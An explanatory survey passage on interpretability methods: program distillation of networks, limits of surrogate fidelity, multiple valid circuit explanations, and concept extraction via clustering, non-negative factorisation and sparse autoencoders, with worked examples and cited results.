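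For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits. There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the clusters, and MIPS chooses the one that gives the shortest program. If c is the carry bit and s and t are the next digits, the program outputs 1 when an odd number of c, s and t are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 when at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the digits from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 with a carry, 1 and 0 with the carry again give 0 with a carry, and 0 and 0 with the carry give 1. The result is 100, which is 4 in binary. This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard algorithm that MIPS recovered without learning from human code. Michaud and colleagues proved formally that the program can add any two binary numbers, but the proof doesn't cover the network, which could still make mistakes on very long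 numbers.

MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark includes only tasks that the recurrent networks learned perfectly, so the success rate applies only to such networks. MIPS failed when noise obscured the clusters or when a network stored information in continuous quantities, as happened in tasks that involved finding the most frequent number so far.

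Engineers can also train a network that is already a readable program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that each position in the input has a fixed set of named variables. Its attention heads, the components that move information between positions, compare two variables according to a learned rule and write the result to a new variable. In one task, the input is a sequence such as "a1b2b2a", and the network has to output the number that followed the final letter when that letter appeared earlier. One head copies the preceding symbol to each position. A head in the next layer finds a number preceded by "a" and copies it, so the network outputs 1.

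Choosing which variable a head reads is an all-or-nothing decision, so ordinary training cannot adjust it in small steps. Friedman and colleagues instead train probabilities over the options, gradually sharpen them, and then keep the most probable option. The resulting network translates directly into Python.

These programs reached over 99 percent accuracy on five of seven tasks with short inputs, but only 76 percent on listing symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The programs were not always easy to understand, even though each line was readable. One sorting program had about 300 lines, plus a table of weights, and combined many rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attended to a 1 for early positions and to a 4 for later ones. A person can write a sorting solution with two layers of one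 head each.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found errors that the usual tests miss. A program for listing symbols by frequency got 83 percent of individual symbols right but only 16 percent of complete answers. Another, which counts how often each symbol occurs, was perfect on its test sample but output "six" when given seven copies of "4". Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because that answer never occurred in the training data. Lee and colleagues then tested a similar program on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven symbols from a set of six, and it failed on 42. A random test of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78 percent of the time. Five new networks, trained with added examples of larger counts, were correct on every input.

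Turning the learned probabilities into definite choices can also change the network. In one run on addition, a partly trained network got 90.5 percent of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent. The program may therefore describe the final, restricted network exactly but poorly describe the network as it was just before extraction.

### Distilling language models

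Recent attempts to distil language models cover narrow tasks or individual layers. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) distils a language model's decisions into a tree. The model supervises another system and chooses how that system should recover from problems. The tree starts with short rules and adds a condition when the model's answer contradicts one of them. It uses only rules that the model has confirmed in more than one episode, and passes other cases to the model. The tree's thresholds are the numbers in the model's instructions. This makes the rules easy to read, but the tree cannot express anything the model relies on that its instructions don't mention.

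*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examines a DeBERTa language model trained to score essays. Its surrogate is a random forest that predicts the model's scores from measured features of the essays. The forest reproduced 81 to 95 percent of the variance in those scores, depending on the condition, while simpler summaries based on theory did worse. The paper calls an explanation "faithful" if it reproduces the scores, which is fidelity in the sense used here. It also warns that the surrogate does not completely decompose the model's predictions. Students could most need an explanation for the essays on which the surrogate and the model differ greatly.

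*SymTorch* (2026) replaces some layers of a language model with formulas. Replacing one to seven layers made the model 2 to 19 percent faster and reduced its memory use by up to 18.7 percent. Replacing the layers also gave consistently better results than skipping them, which shows that formulas can reproduce part of what the layers compute. But the variables in such a formula come from the model's activations, so a reader who can follow the arithmetic still has to find out what the variables stand for.

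### The same outputs from different computations

Even perfect fidelity does not show that a surrogate and a network use the same concepts. Suppose a network flags photographs that show a wheel or a window, but not both. Two rules describe its outputs:

- Rule A checks whether the photograph shows at least one of the parts and whether it shows both. It flags the photograph if the answers are yes and no.
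- Rule B checks whether there is a wheel without a window, and whether there is a window without a wheel. It flags the photograph if either answer is yes.

| Wheel | Window | A: at least one | A: both | B: wheel only | B: window only | Flagged by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
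| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The rules agree on every possible input, so more photographs cannot distinguish them, as they could in the wolf and snow example. If the network computes its answer as in rule A, rule B has 100 percent fidelity but names two concepts the network doesn't use.

A surrogate guaranteed to give the same outputs as a model may still compute them differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate faithful if it provably equals the model on every input, and distinguishes such surrogates from those with measured fidelity. It describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. The single tree does not combine the results of many trees as the forest does, so "faithful" here again means fidelity to the model's outputs.

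Knowing that a tree produced a model's training data doesn't establish that the model encodes that tree either. *Pando* (2026) trains language models on decisions generated by small decision trees, so the inputs that should matter are known exactly. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models encode these trees.

People who distil parts of a network can reasonably reply that a surrogate for the parts has to match more than the final output. In the example, we could look for a value inside the network that represents "both parts" and set it to "yes" for a photograph with only a wheel. If the network follows rule A, this change will make it stop flagging the photograph. Rule B contains no such value, so it predicts no such effect.

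In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to ordinary transformers that were not designed to be readable. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the components of a transformer. They first rewrite the trained network as an equivalent RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part that is sufficient for the task. For small transformers that also handle inputs longer than those in training, this often yields a simple program. They consider these results the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement such programs internally.

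Working with parts of a network also makes the search easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) builds a transformer whose components each have few inputs and runs symbolic regression on each component separately. The search then reliably finds exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils suitable networks into decision trees in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods that use only data or queries. The algorithm uses the network's activations, which it assumes represent the tree's intermediate steps linearly. A network that works differently from a tree may not meet this condition.

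### How many explanations fit one small network

If the network is small enough, researchers can determine by brute force how far the parts narrow down the answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function in the wheel and window example. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

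One search started with circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. The researchers removed everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each one, they listed every way to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

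The other search started with two algorithms for XOR. The researchers looked for groups of units that matched an algorithm's intermediate values and tested them with interchange interventions, which copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. So interventions on this network's parts did not determine which algorithm it used, even without the arbitrarily complex maps that Sutter and colleagues warn about.

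When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

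These totals exaggerate how many different ideas are involved. Two explanations count separately if they place the same algorithm in different units, and there are only 56 formulas for XOR within the depth limit the researchers set. XOR has just four combinations of inputs, so it is easy to explain in many ways. Networks trained to compute several functions had fewer explanations, although adding functions beyond four made no significant difference. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how many explanations would fit a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

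In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. A stricter test might require an explanation to account for the units it leaves out, which would exclude circuits that work only because the researchers removed the rest of the network. Alternatively, people could accept several explanations if each helps them predict or control the network. That fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the right way to divide a network depends on the purpose, but it means giving up the idea that the network has a single set of concepts.

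### The vocabulary is fixed in advance

Even if researchers agreed on a single surrogate, they would have chosen most of its vocabulary themselves:

| Surrogate | Chosen beforehand | Found by training or search |
|---|---|---|
| Soft decision tree | Pixels, depth of the tree | Filters, class probabilities at the leaves |
| Force formula | Masses, charges, displacements, distance, permitted operators | The formula and its constants |
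| MIPS program | Bits and whole numbers, permitted operations | What each variable stores, update rules |
| Transformer Program | Number of variables and of their possible values, types of operation | Matching rules, meanings of new variables |

Cranmer and colleagues replaced the particles' positions with displacements and distances before the search, which makes an inverse-square law easy to write down. If the permitted operators had not included division or powers, the search would have had to approximate the law.

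A fixed vocabulary can also hide a concept. Suppose a wolf classifier relies on a fur texture that people have no word for, and we distil the classifier into a tree over "snow", "pointed ears" and "fir trees". If the texture usually occurs with snow, the tree will contain a rule about snow. The rule may have high fidelity on ordinary photographs, but the concept the network uses cannot appear in the tree. Distillation usually produces rules over symbols people already have, so it rarely reveals a new concept.

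Partial exceptions include the carry bit that MIPS found in addition and the forces that Cranmer's networks learned. Nobody supplied either concept in advance, but people recognised both because they already knew them. Friedman and colleagues found a less familiar concept when they trained a program to recognise names in news articles. They fixed the number of word variables and the number of values each could take, but training determined which words shared a value. The program was more likely to label a word as a location if the preceding word belonged to a group that included "at" and "In". They describe the group as including prepositions, but "Saturday" and "match" are also among its most common words, so "preposition" would be the wrong name for it.

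## Concepts extracted by clustering and matrix factorisation

Researchers can also look for recurring patterns in the activations of an ordinary trained network, without using labels, prototypes or a surrogate. A person then looks at the inputs behind each pattern to decide what they have in common. Poeta and colleagues call these patterns unsupervised concept bases and define them as clusters of similar samples.

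### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE. It explains one class at a time, such as police vans, using about 50 pictures:

1. Cut each picture into segments of similar pixels. ACE does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects as well as parts and textures.
2. Resize every segment to the network's usual input size and record its activation in a chosen layer.
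3. Group the activations with k-means, an algorithm that looks for k centres with the smallest total squared distance between each activation and its nearest centre. Discard segments that are far from their centre.
4. Treat each cluster as a set of examples of one concept and compute its TCAV score.

Fifty pictures yield up to 7,250 segments, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts might matter. The most important concept for an image classifier recognising basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected.

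The network never compares a segment with a cluster centre, so a cluster can be coherent without affecting the output. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested their concepts on 1,000 new pictures from 100 classes. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify over 80 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 classes, the network classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly.

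This is good evidence that the segments matter to the network, but a segment, like a prototype's patch, does not show which of its properties matter. The segments also sit on a plain background, which the network rarely saw in training and which may influence the activations.

### Factorising the activations

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and a window. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow several concepts at once. They collect pictures that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut them into rectangular crops. The crops' activations form the rows of a matrix A, which must not contain negative numbers. CRAFT then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

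A ≈ UW.

In non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop.

Suppose a layer has two units, and that crops showing a wheel, a window and both give the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 4). With semicolons between rows, one exact factorisation is

[3 1; 1 3; 4 4] = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] × [3 1; 1 3].

The concept vectors are (3, 1) for "wheel" and (1, 3) for "window". The last row of U is (1, 1), so the third crop contains one of each, and (3, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 4).

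But we could also choose (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the concept vectors and let U equal A. This factorisation is just as exact, and now every crop contains both concepts. Infinitely many pairs of vectors between these two would work as well.

The ambiguity disappears if some crops give a unit an activation of exactly zero. In the earlier example, the activations were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A sum without negative terms can produce (1, 0) only from vectors whose second entry is zero, and (0, 1) only from vectors whose first entry is zero, so the standard axes are the only solution, apart from order and scale. Unlike the sparsity rule, the non-negativity rule gives the same answer however many car photographs the collection contains, but it depends on keeping the network's own units as axes.

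Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may find solutions that are not unique. Their results varied little between runs, but an algorithm can repeatedly find the same solution even when others are equally good.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the concepts' amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1 and passes the resulting activations to the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept i is

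Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and M₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. It is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept i still varies. For example, if Y = 2M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices changed the output faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores.

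If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This can split the concept into sub-concepts.

In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this to two concepts that the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. A heatmap would have shown which parts of the image led to the classification, but not which concepts those parts matched.

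### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ACE and CRAFT both look for a dictionary W and coefficients U that minimise ‖A − UW‖², the total squared reconstruction error. The two methods differ only in which matrices they allow. Principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions of greatest variation, also fits this description, as do sparse autoencoders, which use larger dictionaries.

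With two concepts, the three crops above give:

| Method | Constraint | Concept vectors | Wheel | Window | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | (2, 2), (4, 4) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Principal components | Rows of W are perpendicular and have length one | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 and −1.41 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 5.66 and 0 |
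| Non-negative factorisation | U and W have no negative entries | (3, 1), (1, 3) is one solution | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

K-means assumes that every input contains exactly one concept. It groups the wheel crop with the window crop because they are closer to each other than to the third crop, so its concepts are something like "one part" and "two parts". Principal component analysis assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that the important ones vary most. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that it may miss the dog's head in a set of dog pictures because every picture has one. Non-negative factorisation assumes that concepts add up and never cancel, which suits objects made of parts but not a concept like "window rather than wheel".

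They compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes in three networks. For one of the networks, a ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Difference between concepts from different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

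No method is best on every measure. The paper favours non-negative factorisation as a compromise, and people tend to find its concepts easier to interpret. But all the errors are large, so the extracted concepts leave out much of each activation. The last column compares subsets of the data for one network, so it doesn't show whether a retrained network would have the same concepts.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this account to concept bottleneck models, whose concept scores it also treats as non-negative. Any set of concept vectors then defines a cone, which contains every activation that is a sum of non-negative multiples of those vectors. In our example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) give a narrow wedge, and the standard axes give the whole quadrant. Both cones contain all three activations, so the data do not determine which to choose.

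Some concepts fit none of these constraints well. Bhalla and colleagues found that a Llama model's activations for ages, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves and surfaces. K-means would cut such a curve into pieces, and the number of pieces would depend on k.

### Whether the list is complete

A good reconstruction may still omit a small part of the activation on which the network's output depends. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone. Their completeness score is

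η = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) = y] − a) / (P[f(x) = y] − a).

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the input x, y is the correct label, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The vector v(x) contains the concept scores, which are the inner products of the activation and the concept vectors, with small values trimmed. The function g turns these scores back into an activation, and h is the rest of the network. In practice, g is a small trained network.

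Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the concepts alone gave about 88.8 percent (50 + 0.97 × 40).

Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. One adds the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each adds. With m concepts, the share of concept i is

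sᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. Consider the network from the previous section that flags a photograph if it shows a wheel or a window but not both. Assume that it is always right and that all four combinations are equally common. Knowing only about wheels, or only about windows, gives 50 percent accuracy and a completeness of 0, while knowing both gives 1. Whichever concept comes second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. Yeh and colleagues use an example of this kind to show why one should evaluate concepts together, and note that TCAV might miss such concepts.

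But the pair "at least one part" and "both parts" is also complete, and so is the pair "wheel only" and "window only". In these two pairs, either concept alone gives 75 percent accuracy and a completeness of 0.5, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 each. All three vocabularies have the same completeness, split equally between their two concepts, whichever vocabulary the network uses.

The problem is more general because g may be any function. If we ignore the trimming, g can undo any invertible mixing of the concept vectors, so enough random vectors would almost surely be complete too, as in a concept bottleneck. The formula also compares only accuracies, so the network and the reconstruction may still disagree on individual inputs.

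A complete set of concepts need not be intelligible either. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict conditions, principal components maximise a score closely related to completeness, but they describe these components as hard for people to interpret. Any intelligibility comes from a second objective in their own method, which rewards concept vectors that lie close to their nearest patches and differ from each other.

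They tested the new method on synthetic pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches nearest to each extracted concept and chose the shape they had in common. Each student judged two methods, and each method had eight judges. From five concepts per method, they identified an average of 5.0 relevant shapes with the new method, 3.9 with principal components, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. For ACE, the students agreed with the majority's answer on 4.6 of the five concepts, so people can agree on what a concept shows even if it is a duplicate or irrelevant to the labels.

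In the film reviews, two of the four concepts were negative and two positive. Adding five phrases typical of the first negative concept to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364, although this concept had the larger Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews.

### Tests with people

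Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to find the odd one out among six images. Participants were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for concepts that people had labelled. In a second test, 30 participants chose four segments of one concept over four random segments of the same class 95.6 percent of the time. When they described a concept in one word, 56 percent on average used the most common word or a synonym. Participants therefore recognised that segments belonged together much more reliably than they agreed on what the segments showed.

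Fel, Picard and colleagues ran a similar test with five crops, one of which was an intruder from another concept of the same class. The 36 machine learning experts found the intruder 70.2 percent of the time and the 37 non-experts 61.1 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With sub-concepts, these figures rose to 74.8 and 67.0 percent, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

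They also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output. Participants studied pictures with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for new pictures. These are the average accuracies over three sessions:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Red foxes and kit foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
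| GradCAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped participants a great deal in the husky and wolf task, which involved finding a bias. In the fox task, which involved more complex failures, participants did worse with any of these explanations than without one. A concept that makes sense to people may therefore help them only if the network's mistakes are simple enough to describe with it.

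Tests with fixed answers can overstate how well people understand a concept. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined an older test in which participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it. When pictures from the middle of the activation ranking replaced the strongly activating ones, participants were still right 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. They could apparently rule out an answer without knowing what the unit responded to.

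Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click where a feature was active in a new picture, or to describe the feature in their own words. They analysed responses from 377 participants about sparse autoencoder features from six image networks. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, at 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet they were least accurate at locating these features, and their descriptions of them agreed least. Confidence differed little between the networks, so this result is mainly a reason not to treat confidence as evidence that a feature's name is right.

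### Clusters and human categories

Clusters in language models can be compared more directly with existing categories. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, grouped about 210,000 words from news articles into 1,000 clusters by their activations in the language model BERT. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and found 87.1 percent of them meaningful. But only 30 percent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90 percent of a cluster's words had the same tag. Fewer matched any other existing set of categories. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and another contained those used for amounts of money, a distinction the usual tags don't make. A third grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with words for mothers and aunts.

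*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 83 to 87 percent of last-layer clusters in BERT and two related models matched a part of speech. These models had probably been trained to label parts of speech. If so, the match mostly reflects that task, and the same kind of network can have quite different clusters after different training.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from classic psychology experiments, with 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. It clustered the items' vectors from more than 40 language models, using as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.55 when measured at each model's best layer. The vectors were much less informative about which items people consider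 typical of a category, such as a robin among birds. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. A cluster can therefore have roughly the same members as a human category but a different internal structure.

Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) found that classifiers recognised clusters in a small digit network more accurately than concepts people had defined. As they note, this is unsurprising, since a cluster consists of activations that are close together. The result therefore may not show that clusters are closer to the network's own concepts.

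### Settings and names

These methods need no labelled examples, but someone still has to choose settings such as which layer to analyse. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and chose a late one, mixed_8, as a compromise between textures and objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, uses layer mixed4c and ten clusters by default, and lets users change both. Fel, Picard and colleagues warn that late layers can merge several concepts into one, which is why CRAFT returns to earlier layers.

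There is also no settled way to choose the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues ran ACE with 15 clusters on the synthetic shapes and 150 on animal photographs. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing the number of clusters, found them unreliable and settled on 1,000 by inspection. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) describes the same difficulty and also uses 1,000. With fewer clusters, percentages and amounts of money might have formed a single concept.

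The extracted concepts also depend on how the inputs are cut up. ACE's segments follow the edges in a picture, so they favour objects and areas of uniform texture, while CRAFT's rectangular crops often include some background. The constraint on the factorisation determines whether such a crop can be assigned several concepts.

Finally, somebody has to name each extracted concept. For one of ACE's concepts, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Checking whether the concept includes a picture of only legs would help decide between these names, because the picture shows part of a person but no face or head.

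## Concepts as features of a sparse autoencoder

The methods in the previous section extracted from a handful to about a thousand concepts. A language model probably distinguishes far more things than that, and more than there are units in any of its layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also factorise activations, but engineers can train them with the same tools as other networks, on hundreds of millions of activations or more. Their dictionaries can therefore contain tens of thousands of vectors.

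### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but a plane can represent three concepts if they rarely occur together. Suppose the vectors for "wheel", "snow" and "fur" have length one and are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the inner product of its vector with the activation and replacing negative results with zero. A photograph of a wheel has the activation (1, 0), which gives 1 for "wheel" and 0 for the other two. A wheel in snow has the activation (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for "wheel", 0.5 for "snow" and 0 for "fur", so both concepts are still recognisable. But a photograph with all three has the activation (0, 0), the same as a photograph with none of them.

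Researchers call this superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe it as a way for a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at a time. Spaces with more dimensions have much more room for it. In 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so thousands of vectors can share the space with little interference. Superposition would explain why one neuron may respond to both cats and cars, since many concept vectors have a component along that neuron's axis.

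If networks store concepts this way, a dictionary needs more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. Such a dictionary can reconstruct each activation in infinitely many ways, and SAE training favors those that use few vectors.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

For an activation x, the encoder computes the coefficients f and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

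The columns of W₂ are the dictionary vectors. Each has its own SAE unit, whose activity is the matching entry of f. The original design, the ReLU SAE, replaces negative scores with zero and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f).

A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. Engineers fix each dictionary vector's length at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors. The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If x is 3 times one dictionary vector, the best coefficient a minimises (3 − a)² + λa, so a = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the unit's activity is 2.5 instead of 3.

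Later designs try to avoid this. The table shows what three encoders do with the scores 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5:

| Design | Rule | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replace negative scores with zero | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | Keep the k largest scores | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 1.5 for the second unit and 0.3 for the others | Keep scores above each unit's learned threshold | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 |

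TopK needs no penalty, but it allows every input the same number of active units, however complicated the input is. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs.

### From active units to concepts and propositions

Researchers usually have a language model name SAE units, because there are tens of thousands of them. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers give the language model texts on which a unit is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and the model proposes a concept that the first group has in common. They score the proposal by having a language model mark which texts contain the concept and comparing the marks with the unit's activity. Units in early SAEs received names such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

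Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, one of the numbers that represent an input, from a concept, a characteristic that one can describe in words. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) adds that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". These are propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false, or that a system can pursue as a goal. One also needs to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because representing a war as having happened differs greatly from having a war as a goal.

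Many researchers nevertheless hoped that SAEs would provide a complete list of a network's concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote proposals to enumerate all of a model's features and use them to verify, for example, that it will never lie. Verifying that would take more than a list of concepts, because on Chalmers's account lying also involves beliefs and intentions. The experiments below test whether SAEs can provide such a list.

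### Missing and composite units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units have no smaller components). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 vectors, and tested completeness by moving units from one SAE to another, which they call stitching.

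For each unit in a larger SAE, they found the most similar dictionary vector in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the unit novel. Adding novel units to the smaller SAE improved its reconstructions on average, so these units contained information it lacked. Adding units with a closer counterpart tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Replacing the counterparts with these units avoided this.

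Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this unit was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Even doubling the dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 units lowered the average error, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there was no sign of a size at which the dictionary was complete.

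A larger dictionary can also replace simple concepts with combinations of them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six vectors can describe a blue square with two active units, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine vectors can have a unit for each combination, so it can describe the same square with one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" unit, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. It favoured a separate vector for cars in the wheel and window example for the same reason.

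To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to reconstruct each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also gave a language model the descriptions of a vector's components and asked it which of five SAE units had those components. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

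This is good evidence that the components are related to the original units, but weaker evidence that they make up those units. The four wrong answers were random units, so a rough resemblance could be enough to find the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and the other 45 percent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity rule and dictionary size, so there is no reason to think its units are atomic either. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

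### Different concepts from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same network with the same data, design and dictionary size may still learn different concepts, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 units and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

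The order of the units is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors, and counted a unit as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the units were shared, and only 30 percent for SAEs with about 131,000 units on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

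The difference between the models may come from dictionary size, because in Pythia the overlap also fell as the number of units grew. Longer training increased the overlap. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35 percent of an SAE's units still appeared in no other run. A curve that levels off fit the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero.

The unshared units were harder to name on average, but some had convincing descriptions. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who trained only that other SAE might never have found the legal-language concept.

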